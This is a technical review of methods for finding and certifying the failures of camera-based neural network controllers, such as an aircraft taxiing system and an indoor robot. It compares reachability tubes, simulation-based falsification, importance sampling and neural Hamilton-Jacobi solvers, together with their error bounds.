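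The study assumes that an ideal controller could reach the goal from any state that is not already a collision, rather than computing a tube for a perfect network. This is slightly too generous because the robot's state includes its speed, and its acceleration is limited. A robot moving toward a wall may already be too close to stop. Some of the failing states right beside obstacles may therefore be impossible for any controller to recover from, and the study does not separate them out.

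**Furniture.** Many failing states lie in a strip around tables and chairs. In the simulated runs, the robot plans a path around the obstacle but turns too little and hits the corner of a table or the legs of a chair. This close to the obstacle, even a small error in the waypoint causes a collision, and the obstacle blocks much of the view. When Chakraborty and Bansal started the robot farther from the chairs, the network produced a better waypoint and the robot reached its goal. They take this as confirmation that the blocked view caused the failure. But moving the robot back also gives it more room to turn, so the test can't separate the two causes.

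The robot needs a gap more than 40 cm wide, but from some states the network places the waypoint in a narrower one, such as between a chair and a table, and the robot gets stuck against the furniture. The network is also unreliable in passages that are wide enough. A single colour image does not directly measure distance, and Chakraborty and Bansal suggest that adding depth information might help.

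In the original tests by Bansal and colleagues, a conventional planner with perfect depth images succeeded 87% of the time on the same routes when it used only the current image, and 98% when it also kept a map built from earlier ones. The planner differs from the network in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that remembering what the robot has already passed could matter more than depth alone.

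In one recess, the robot only has to go straight, but the network places the waypoint inside the wall to its right and the robot crashes. Other walls don't cause this problem. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured this wall to match one of the others, the predicted waypoint moved to the open floor, so the wall's colour affects the prediction. It is unclear how. The original colour may resemble the floor, or the new one may make the wall's lower edge easier to detect. The published test also covers only the predicted waypoint, with no new run to show that the robot gets out.

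The robot drives into a glass door with a low wooden panel. The floor is visible through the glass, and Chakraborty and Bansal conclude that the network treats obstacles that look low as open space. They did not test this by replacing the glass with an opaque surface, so their explanation is only an interpretation of the image.

Later work found similar categories without manual sorting. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, recorded collisions by the same navigator and had an AI model that interprets images write a probable cause for each one. A language model then sorted the explanations into groups, including thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. The overlap with the 2022 findings suggests these were recurring problems rather than isolated cases.

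It does not confirm the causes, because the model also worked by inspecting images. On a separate set of robot-arm failures with expert explanations, another language model judged that the model's explanations matched the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. Gupta and his co-authors warn that such explanations can be plausible but wrong, and recommend checking them with causal tests or simulation.

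### Large errors that are safe and small errors that are not

A simpler way to look for dangerous images is to measure the network's error at each state and flag the largest errors. While building a detector that warns of failures during operation, Chakraborty and colleagues compared labels made this way with labels from the tube. Each method flagged some images that the other did not.

At one state the paper highlights, the prediction error is above the threshold, but the aircraft taxies safely. The paper suggests that the steering corrects the effect of the error later in the run. At another state, the error is below the threshold, but the aircraft leaves the runway. Because the safe state has the larger error, any threshold low enough to flag the failing state also flags the safe one.

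This can happen because the steering command depends on −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, so even large errors in the estimated position p̂ and heading θ̂ can cancel. For example, if the position estimate is 4.4 m too high and the heading estimate is 7.4° too low, the controller gives the same command as it would with perfect estimates.

The effect of a perception error also depends on where the aircraft starts. An aircraft that starts 9 m off centre, pointing 15° outward, drifts at most 9.87 m from the centreline with perfect perception. If the network estimates its position as 3 m too close to the centreline throughout, it reaches 10.08 m and fails. When the aircraft started on the centreline, even the 8 m error in the earlier example did not take it off the runway.

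The true error also can't be measured in operation, because that requires knowing the true state. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tested two methods that estimate how uncertain the network is. For one, they trained five copies of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and flagged images on which the copies disagreed. This ensemble missed a group of failing states where all five copies made confident but wrong predictions. It also raised false alarms near the middle of the state space, where the copies disagreed but the aircraft was safe. Networks that share a design can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

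The other method, known as SCOD, comes from Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. It measures how unfamiliar an image is to a network that has already been trained. The score for an image I is

Unc(I) = Tr(F_I Σ),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix F_I describes how strongly small changes to the network's weights would alter its prediction for this image. The matrix Σ describes how much freedom the training data leave in those weights. It is small for changes that would spoil the predictions on the training images and large for changes that would hardly affect them. The score is therefore high if the prediction depends on aspects of the network that training did not pin down.

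SCOD matched the tube better than the other two methods, but it still misrepresented the failures, mainly in the left half of the state space. A high score means that an image is unusual for the network, but it does not indicate how far the aircraft is from the edge or whether later images will allow a correction.

The comparison is limited because Chakraborty and colleagues present it as overlaid maps, without a count of how often each method agrees with the tube. They also judge the other methods against the tube, which is itself an approximation. The two highlighted states are stronger evidence because the team simulated a run from each and saw the outcome. Unlike the ensemble and SCOD, tube labels require a simulator and a new computation whenever the steering rule or the safety requirement changes.

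### How strong the causal evidence is

Only three of the tests above edited an image: the patch over the marking, the marking blended into the night image, and the recoloured wall. Of these, only the patch test included a new closed-loop run. The explanations for the edge failures, the asymmetry, the faint centreline, the narrow gaps and the glass door all come from someone looking at the images and finding a likely reason.

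Research on self-driving cars has checked image edits more strictly. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from hundreds of real driving images and measured how far the planned path moved in six driving systems. They checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of editing itself, they also pasted patches onto empty road, which had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

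They also darkened the images to look like night, which should not have changed the plan. In all six systems, this moved the planned path further on average than removing the pedestrian did. A change in a network's output after an edit therefore means little until we know how much an irrelevant edit changes it. The wall test lacks this comparison. If recolouring the ceiling also moved the waypoint, we could conclude little about the wall.

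However, Yang and colleagues tested only single plans on recorded images, so their results don't show whether a car would have hit anyone. By contrast, in testing the patch over the runway marking, Chakraborty and Bansal followed the aircraft to the end of its run, but they report no control patch on bare runway.

A successful edit at one state also shows the marking's effect on only one trajectory, not how much of the failure region the marking explains. To measure that with the tube method, an analyst could cover the marking in every stored image, recompute the commands and the tube, and check which states across the whole grid are no longer in the failure region.

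Without such measurements, the list of causes depends on what the analysts happened to investigate. Chakraborty and Bansal acknowledge that they did most of this analysis manually. They investigated the parts of the region that looked odd, so they could easily have missed a cause that adds a few failing states everywhere without producing a visible bulge. They do not report what share of the failing states each cause accounts for.

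The diagnoses are also based on simulated images. The controller does better at night around 110 m because the marking is nearly invisible in X-Plane's night-time images. On a real runway, the aircraft's own lights or a more sensitive camera might make the marking visible and remove this advantage.

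## Why not simply simulate and look for crashes?

The most direct way to find a controller's failures is to run it in a simulator from many starting situations and record which runs fail. Engineers call this falsification, because one failing run disproves the claim that the system always meets its requirement. The method needs only a simulator that can start in a chosen situation, without a grid or equations of motion.

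Most falsification tools also give each run a robustness score, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. If the requirement is to stay on the runway, this score equals the value function V at the run's starting state, so each simulation computes V at only one state.

### Four thousand random runs

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* tested Boeing's TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test situations, runs them in a simulator and records the scores. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images the network had learned from, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps in the training data. Each situation had six parameters: the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m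 from the centreline and up to 30° off the runway's direction. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. The team found the trouble with shadows and with the runway crossing by plotting the scores against each parameter. The plots also showed consistent failures in the early morning, which the team put down to dim light. At 8 am the controller did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the cloud.

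A random sample of 4,000 runs gives the overall success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, however many parameters there are. The grid method, by contrast, needs a separate table for every combination of time, cloud and rain. But random runs show only roughly where the failures are, because 4,000 points spread over six parameters are about as dense as a grid with four points in each direction.

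### Redesigning the network

The team next used the same scenario generator to produce new training images, keeping the training set the same size as Boeing's.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random situations | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread situations | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

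Retraining on varied situations removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the failures at the crossing. For the last network in the table, the team took half of the training images from the 400 m around the crossing. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed by several metres. This network also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained networks.

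VerifAI can also search for failures automatically by cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the distribution of test situations toward those with the worst scores. After about 1,200 runs of the network that had been retrained on random situations, the distribution had 95% of its probability between 1,200 and 1,600 m, where the crossing is.

However, adding these failures to the training set did not help. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the team continued training the same network with 20% more images from the general scenario. It stayed at 82% with images from the cross-entropy distribution and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. The team considers even the best network's 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system.

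### Guided search

Other methods use the scores to decide what to simulate next. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. A genetic algorithm merges and mutates the situations that came closest to failure. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next test. Some tools learn a substitute for the whole system that takes less computation to run than the simulator, and search that instead, as *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes.

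Elimelech and colleagues' own method builds a tree of small changes to the surroundings. After each change, it re-simulates only from the moment the controller's view would first have differed. They compared the methods on a simulated car that steers by camera images, searching for positions of three obstacles that would make it crash.

| Method | Layouts tried before a crash (average) | Controller calls (average) |
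|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search | 89 | 4,524 |

The best method needed about 60% fewer controller calls than random sampling, which is useful but less than an order-of-magnitude reduction. The genetic algorithm tried slightly more layouts than random sampling did.

A score can guide a search only if it gets worse gradually as the situation approaches failure. The runway marking at 110 m may therefore be a hard case. If the marking causes the network to make an error from one start but not from neighbouring ones, the neighbouring runs return to the centreline with good scores, which don't guide the search towards the failure.

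### Failures too rare to hit by chance

Random sampling is impractical when failures are very rare. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a braking system whose camera detects an obstacle in 99% of images. If the system takes 20 images per second and crashes only after missing the obstacle for a full second, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

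Their remedy is adaptive importance sampling. They simulate the car with a distorted detector that misses obstacles more often, and then correct for the distortion:

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(τ)/q(τ) over all runs τ that crash.

Here N is the number of runs, p(τ) is the probability of run τ with the normal detector, and q(τ) is its probability with the distorted one. The distortion is learned in ten rounds of 100 runs. Each round adjusts the detector toward the runs that came closest to a crash. The distorted detector works almost normally at safe distances and misses more often as the cars get close.

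In 10,000 ordinary runs the car never crashed. After the adaptation it crashed in 52 of 100 runs, which gave an estimated crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for an ordinary run. Forcing the detector to miss half of all images caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs, but the sequences of misses behind them were so improbable that the resulting estimate was useless.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is unreliable because Innes and Ramamoorthy used a statistical model of a real detector's accuracy that treats the results for different images at a given distance as independent. A real detector that misses a car in one image will often miss it in the next because the two images are nearly identical, so long runs of misses could be far more common than in the model.

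### Letting reachability direct the search

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines the two approaches by using reachability to decide where falsification is worth trying. It addresses control programs that take one of several branches in every cycle. Four branches and ten cycles give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible branch sequences.

RampoNN computes the range of commands that each branch can issue. It then uses a neural network that models the physical system to bound the score of all runs that begin with the same branches. If the lowest possible score is above zero, none of those runs can fail, and RampoNN discards them together. It passes the uncertain runs to S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool.

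Tsujio and colleagues tested this on a water tank and a car engine, and report that it speeds up the search by up to 98.27%. S-TaLiRo alone reached the three-hour limit without finding the failures that take many cycles to develop. The speedup depends on tight bounds. With an ordinary type of network instead of their specialised one, the bounds were so loose that the method could discard almost nothing. Even the specialised network's bounds can be loose. For the largest engine model, they write that the computed set is 19% larger than the sampled one, but the volumes in their table differ by a factor of 20.

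*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) mentions a related method by Bak and colleagues, who learn a simplified model of a system and falsify it through reachability analysis.

RampoNN has not been applied to a camera-based controller, and its first step would be hard to transfer. That step needs the range of commands over a whole set of states, and finding this range for the taxiing aircraft would require a model of the camera.

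### The reported savings

Both of the reachability studies of TaxiNet compare their computing time with an estimate for simulating a run from every start.

| Study | Reachability | Simulating every start | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (2022) | 6.5 hours | 67.5 days | 6 s |
| Office robot (2022) | 6.5 days | about 11,000 days | 40 s |
| Taxiing, six conditions (2024) | 15 hours | about 70 days | 6 s |

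Nobody ran these simulations in full, and the office estimate is based on ten runs. Its arithmetic is correct, since 24.1 million starts at 40 seconds each would take about 11,150 days, or 30 years.

The 2022 taxiing figure of 67.5 days does not match the number of starts given with it. Chakraborty and Bansal write that they needed about 10⁵ starts, which at 6 seconds each would take 7 days. In 67.5 days, they could do 972,000 runs, which is close to the 1,030,301 points on their grid and to the 10⁶ runs that Chakraborty and colleagues assume in 2024, so the exponent in 10⁵ is probably a misprint. Reachability is about 250 times faster than simulating a million starts, and would be about 26 times faster than simulating 100,000.

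Chakraborty and Bansal also report that random search needed an average of 145 simulations to hit the runway-marking failure once. They present this as evidence that such failures are hard to find, but 145 runs of 6 seconds take less than 15 minutes. In the 6.5 hours needed to compute the tube, random search would have hit the failure about 27 times. Recognising the failure is harder, because an analyst who doesn't yet know about the marking sees only a few more failed runs among many. In the tube, the same failures form a visible bulge at one place on the runway.

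### How much of the saving comes from the table?

Chakraborty and Bansal attribute their method's speed to dynamic programming, which solves the equation step by step by reusing stored values. But their method also renders only one image per grid point and stores the command, while the simulations they compare it with render new images throughout every run. Neither study separates the effect of dynamic programming from the effect of rendering fewer images, so the estimate below is our own analysis.

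Building the table took about 0.023 seconds per grid point, so one 6-second run takes as long as computing 260 table entries, which alone accounts for the 250-fold difference. But a simulation could also use the table, by looking up the command at each step and interpolating between grid points. It would then skip rendering, which Chakraborty and colleagues say takes about 40% of a run's time, as well as running the network and processing its output, which take most of the rest.

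The remaining work is simple arithmetic. With 500 time steps, simulating a run from each of the 1.03 million grid points takes about 515 million steps. The solver updates every grid point 500 times, which is also about 515 million updates. Lin and colleagues solved the taxiing equation on a grid of the same size in at most 2 seconds, using a graphics card and computing the commands from a formula instead of images. Simulating from the table should also take seconds or minutes. The total is about 6.5 hours with either method, so for a fixed controller in fixed surroundings, nearly all of the saving comes from the table rather than the equation.

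This kind of reuse has a precedent. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* sped up its search by computing a set of taxiing runs in advance and interpolating between them to estimate the outcomes of new ones.

Simulations that use the table, like the tube, can miss misleading images that occur between grid points. Full simulations can catch these because they render the view from every state the aircraft visits. A sensible compromise would be to use the table to map all starts, then run full simulations from a few thousand near the edge of the failure region. Four thousand such runs would take less than 7 hours.

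### When the error can change at every step

The equation has a much greater advantage when the state does not determine the perception error. Suppose the error can take either of two values and can switch once per second. A 20-second run then has 2²⁰ error sequences, so checking whether any of them makes the aircraft fail takes about a million simulations from each starting state, even with a table.

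The backward computation needs only one change. If x⁺(e) is the next state when the error is e, the update becomes

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), the smallest V(x⁺(e), t + δ) over all errors e }.

The stored values already account for the worst errors that could follow, so the program only has to compare the two errors possible at the current step. That comparison roughly doubles the work per update, however long the horizon is.

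*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* shows how specific a harmful sequence of image disturbances can be. It uses adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely sequence that leads to failure. At each step, a program for verifying neural networks finds the small pixel changes that push the steering command furthest to one side, so the search only has to choose the direction and strength of the push.

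On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.04 per pixel drove the aircraft off the left side of the runway when they always steered it left. Changes of 0.035 were too weak to do this, but the search still found a failure at that strength by steering the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the team replayed these disturbances from other points along the runway, the controller failed only if the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

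Such a sequence is unlikely to arise by chance. In 400 earlier runs without disturbances, the aircraft always finished within about 1 m of the centreline. When the team replaced the verification program with the strongest of 5,000 random pixel changes at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. Random sampling of errors also missed many unsafe states in a rover test by Lin and colleagues, even with 10,000 runs per state. Guided search does better, but it cannot rule out failures. The stress test found no failure with pixel changes of 0.027 and one at 0.028, but the search may have missed a sequence that causes one at 0.027.

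## Can a neural network replace the grid, and can its answer be trusted?

A grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, but a neural network can represent the same value function with a fixed number of adjustable weights, θ. The network takes a state x and a time t and outputs an estimate V_θ(x, t). The set of states where V_θ(x, 0) is zero or less is called a neural reachable tube. We have to find good weights without knowing the true values, and then determine how far the resulting tube is from the true one.

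### Training on the equation itself

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train the network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They draw random states and times and adjust the weights to reduce the loss

|V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ · |min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H, l(x) − V_θ(x, t) }|.

The first term applies only at the final time T, when the true value is l(x). The second term is the residual, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at the sampled state and time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Training doesn't require correct values for earlier times, because the residual depends only on the velocity f at the sampled state and the network's slopes, which a program computes by differentiating the network.

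A network can have zero residual and still be useless. Suppose the sampled positions extend 15 m to either side of the runway's centreline, so that l = 10 − |p| is never below −5 m. A network that outputs −5 everywhere has zero derivatives, and l − V_θ is never negative, so its residual is zero even though it classifies every start as a failure. The boundary term rules this out by penalizing differences between V_θ and l at the final time. Training therefore starts at the final time and gradually adds earlier times, so that the known values spread backward as they do on a grid.

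The residual depends on slopes, so the network's slopes must be accurate as well as its values. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output is zero below a threshold and a straight line above it. The slopes of such a network are constant on each flat piece and jump where the pieces meet. Bansal and Tomlin use sine units instead. The derivative of a sine is the same wave shifted by a quarter period, so the slopes of a sine network can vary as smoothly as its values. In their tests, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units had mean squared errors about ten times larger than sine networks. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth too, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the difference.

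These tests used a pursuit problem between two vehicles, with three state variables and a known solution. After 16 hours of training, the sine network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Weekly and Bayen's grid solver takes 0.1 seconds on a problem of this kind, so a network makes sense only in higher dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin then posed the same pursuit with six variables, the position and heading of each vehicle. Training took 17 hours and the error hardly changed. However, the answer still depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other, so the surface the network had to learn was no more complicated.

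Bansal and Tomlin also computed tubes with nine and ten variables, which took 20 and 25 hours. The nine-variable tube includes states from which a pursuer can force two other vehicles to collide with each other. Analyzing one pair of vehicles at a time misses these states. No grid solution exists to check these tubes against. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and they note that prediction errors make safety guarantees difficult.

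### The taxiing aircraft in six conditions

Chakraborty and colleagues applied DeepReach to TaxiNet so that one network could cover several kinds of light and weather. The network's inputs are the three state variables, the time of day (morning, evening or night), the cloud cover (clear or overcast) and t. Time of day and cloud cover stay fixed during a run, so they affect the Hamiltonian only through the steering command.

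The team sampled about a million states at random, rendered the images in X-Plane and stored the resulting commands. They then trained a network with three layers of 512 sine units for a 10-second horizon. (The paper's formula computes the tube from the network's output at time T, where V equals l. By the paper's definitions, it should use time 0.) They trained a separate network for each of five runways because training one network on all of them was unstable. They attribute the instability to how different the runways look.

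The computation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 for a grid covering the same five variables. The gain is modest because training took only 2 of the 15 hours, and most of the rest went on rendering images and running TaxiNet, which a grid method also has to do. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the grid's resolution. At the resolution and speed of the 2022 study, six conditions would take about 39 hours, so the 19-hour grid was probably coarser.

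More importantly, the number of samples no longer has to be the product of the number of points along each dimension, so an engineer can add a variable and still render a million images. But the method doesn't indicate whether a million is enough. If the million images are the total for all six conditions, each condition has about as many samples as a grid with 55 points per dimension, or roughly one every 55 cm across the runway.

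The camera also limits how densely the training can check the equation. In the original pursuit problem, a formula gives the velocity, so DeepReach could sample 65,000 new states in each of 100,000 training steps. With a camera, each new state needs a new image, so the taxiing network learned from a fixed set of states. Like the grid, it can miss views between those states that mislead the controller.

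The end of the sampled stretch causes the same problem as the edge of the grid. An aircraft can pass the 250 m mark before the horizon ends, and the training data contain no commands beyond that point.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that their observations align with the earlier grid results, but they compared features only by eye. They did not count the states on which the two tubes disagree, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using the network instead of the grid. The paper's statistical guarantee applies to a separate classifier of camera images, not to the tube.

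### Why a small residual is not enough

If the loss were exactly zero at every state and time, the network would be the true value function. In practice, training stops when the average loss over the sampled points is small, which is much weaker evidence that the network is accurate.

Until the robot comes closest to failure, V should stay constant along its trajectory. The residual is the rate, in metres per second, at which the network's value drifts instead, and this drift accumulates. Suppose V_θ is 1 m too high from the start of a 10-second run until 1.1 seconds before the end, then falls to the correct value over a tenth of a second and stays correct. The residual is 10 m/s during that tenth of a second and zero otherwise. If this happens on one trajectory in a hundred and the residual is zero on the rest, the average residual over all states and times is only 0.001 m/s. Yet any start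 on the affected trajectories with a true value between −1 m and 0 would wrongly count as safe.

An error in V can also cause a much larger error in the tube's boundary. Where V changes by only 5 cm per metre, a 10 cm error moves the boundary by 2 m.

This happens in practice, even in simple systems. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The drone has two state variables and one constant that sets the strength of its motor, so a grid can solve the problem. DeepReach converged to a solution with a mean squared error of 7.81 and a safe set that was far too large, while an improved method reached an error of 0.009. For a racing car with seven state variables, DeepReach's solution stayed at l(x), as if the car could not move.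 Feng and colleagues warn that such solutions can arise even when the training loss appears low.

### Testing a tube by simulation

One remedy is to treat the network's answer as a proposal and test it. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, take the claimed safe set S, the states where V_θ(x, 0) is above some threshold δ. They draw N states from S at random, simulate a run from each and count the number k that fail. If

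Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k,

then with confidence at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of S is unsafe.

When no run fails, the sum has one term and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻⁶,

N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.999) ≈ 13,809.

If more than 0.1% of S were unsafe, each draw would miss the unsafe part with probability below 0.999, and the chance of all 13,809 draws missing it would be less than one in a million. If one of the 13,809 runs fails, the test still gives a bound, but the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. Keeping it at 0.1% despite the failure takes about 16,700 runs.

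Lin and Bansal derive this result from scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on random samples. They also derive it from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound the error rate on similar new ones. In the conformal version, the safe fraction of S follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Requiring this fraction to be at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − β gives the same inequality.

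Allowing some failures can make the certified set much larger. For three vehicles avoiding one another, a problem with nine state variables, an earlier test that allowed no failures certified 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. Lin and Bansal certified 81% by accepting 99.974% safety. They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, this increased the set certified as 99.99% safe from nothing to 19% of the state space.

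The 0.1% in the worked example applies to the distribution the test states came from. If that distribution is uniform over S, a start 8 m off centre counts as much as one on the centreline, although real aircraft start near the centreline far more often. If the unsafe states all fall within the 1% of S where aircraft usually start, up to 10% of real starts could fail. Similarly, if a test mixes six equally large conditions, up to 0.6% of the safe set in any one of them could be wrong.

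The guarantee also covers only the simulator that produced the runs, which for TaxiNet would be X-Plane with its own lighting and paint. At 6 seconds per run, 13,809 full simulations would take 23 hours, longer than computing the tube. Runs that look up stored commands would be much faster, but the guarantee would then apply to the table of commands, not the camera. Chakraborty and colleagues report neither kind of test for their tubes.

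Trying many thresholds δ on the same samples can raise the chance of a false guarantee. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one guarantee is false can be as high as 100β. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, so this chance is still at most 10⁻¹⁴. With no failures and ε = 0.1%, this β raises the number of runs only to about 36,800.

### Proving a bound for every state

A sampling test always leaves a small fraction of states that may be unsafe, and it doesn't identify them. A formal error bound covers every state. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, show that if the boundary error is below ε₁ and the residual below ε₂ at every state and time in the domain, then

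|V(x, t) − V_θ(x, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The bound grows with the remaining time because the drift can accumulate for that long. If ε is the bound at time 0, the set where V_θ is at most ε contains the whole true tube, and every state where V_θ is at most −ε belongs to the tube. For the taxiing aircraft, a residual of up to 0.1 m/s over 10 seconds would give an uncertainty of 1 m. If a network gave the correct value of +0.58 m for the earlier start 8 m out and 20° outward, the residual would have to stay below 0.058 m/s everywhere to prove that start safe.

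Solanki and colleagues establish ε₁ and ε₂ with dReal, a program that searches for a state and time that violate these limits. It checks whole ranges of values at once, so if it reports that no violation exists, the limits are proven. If it finds a possible violation, they train the network further, with 10% of the samples near that point, and run dReal again.

The state in the worked example is a position and a velocity, and the network has just 16 sine units. Proving the bound ε = 0.30 took 23 minutes. At 0.27 the program found a counterexample within 22 seconds, but it proved that bound in 46 minutes after the network was retrained. It then proved 0.243 in 92 minutes but failed at 0.219. The starting set is a circle described by x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. Raising its boundary from level 0 to level 0.243 would increase its radius from 0.71 to 0.86, so even the best bound is loose.

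The taxiing network has 1,536 units, and Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits network size in practice. The camera is a more basic obstacle, because the residual contains the steering command, which depends on the camera image and has no formula. Sampling rendered states cannot establish a bound on the residual, just as it cannot establish the Lipschitz constant in the grid method.

Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, make the same point about systems with random disturbances, where V is the probability of ending in the target set. They write that an "empirical loss or sampled maximum alone is insufficient". Their certificate's upper bound counts every trajectory that leaves the domain as hitting the target, and its lower bound counts none of them. A similar rule would account for the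 uncertainty about an aircraft that runs past the 250 m mark. They complete the proof only for a game with one state variable. Their networks for three, four and ten variables have no certificates, although the ten-variable one is within about 1% of a reference solution on the slices they checked.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that learns a neural model of the closed loop from sampled data. The method then alternates between searching for counterexamples and using mixed-integer programming to try to prove the value network correct. The learned model removes the need for a formula for the closed loop, but a proof about the model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

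### Solvers for more dimensions

Feng and colleagues improve the training by giving the network approximate values to learn from, which they compute using model predictive control. From each sampled state, they simulate 100 random variations of a command sequence, keep the one that stays furthest from failure, and repeat this ten times. The network then has to match these values and satisfy the equation. In a final stage, they penalise the network more heavily for classifying a failing state as safe.

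The table shows how much of the state space each method could certify as 99.9% safe in a sampling test like Lin and Bansal's.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Control data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus motor strength | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber benchmark | 40 | 38.2% | not reported | 97.1% |

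For the drone, the true safe set is 26.2% of the space, so the combined method recovers nearly all of it. Training took 5 hours for the seven-variable car and 2.8 hours for the 40-variable benchmark, which suggests that the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty. All four problems have horizons of 1 to 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the taxiing network.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) changes which states are used for training. Its method, Steer2Reach, simulates trajectories under the commands that are best according to the current network, adds some noise, and trains on the states those trajectories visit. It needs no control data and no gradual extension of the time range. It also uses swish units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so sine units are not essential for good results.

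Park and Tu compared it with Feng and colleagues' method. In the table below, the error is the typical size of the mistake in V relative to the typical size of V. The overlap measures how closely the states that the network classifies as safe match those from which its own commands avoid failure in simulation, and 1 is a perfect match.

| State variables | Error, control data | Error, steering | Overlap, control data | Overlap, steering |
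|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (drone) | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| 3 (pursuit) | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| 7 (racing car) | no exact solution | no exact solution | 0.960 | 0.736 |
| 13 (quadrotor) | no exact solution | no exact solution | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| 40 (benchmark) | 0.568 | 0.098 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

Steering is more accurate wherever an exact solution is available, but it does much worse on the car. Park and Tu suspect that small errors in simulating the car's abrupt dynamics send the trajectories to the wrong states, which the network then trains on. A network can have a large error in V and still get the tube nearly right, because the tube depends only on where V changes sign. In the 40-variable row, the network trained on control data has an error of 57% in V but an overlap of 98%.

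Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, use neither a grid nor a network. They add a small smoothing term of strength δ to the equation (here δ is not the threshold used earlier) and estimate the value at a state x by averaging over random points y around it:

v(x) = −(1/c) · ln( average of exp(−c · l(y)) ).

The method samples points from a bell-shaped distribution that widens as the horizon gets longer. The coefficient c depends on the dynamics and on the slopes of v, so the method holds c fixed, computes v, updates c and repeats. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially. On two-player pursuit problems, the relative error against grid solutions was between 0.03 and 0.20.

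Molu and colleagues also ran the method on a rocket game with 45 variables. The change between repetitions fell almost to zero, which shows that the calculation converged, but it could have converged to a wrong answer. The formula is exact only when the Hamiltonian is proportional to the square of the slopes. Otherwise the method ignores how c varies from place to place, and its error bound gets worse where c varies quickly. A fixed controller's Hamiltonian is proportional to the slopes themselves, so the formula is not exact for it, and a command that changes abruptly near a painted marking could make c vary quickly.

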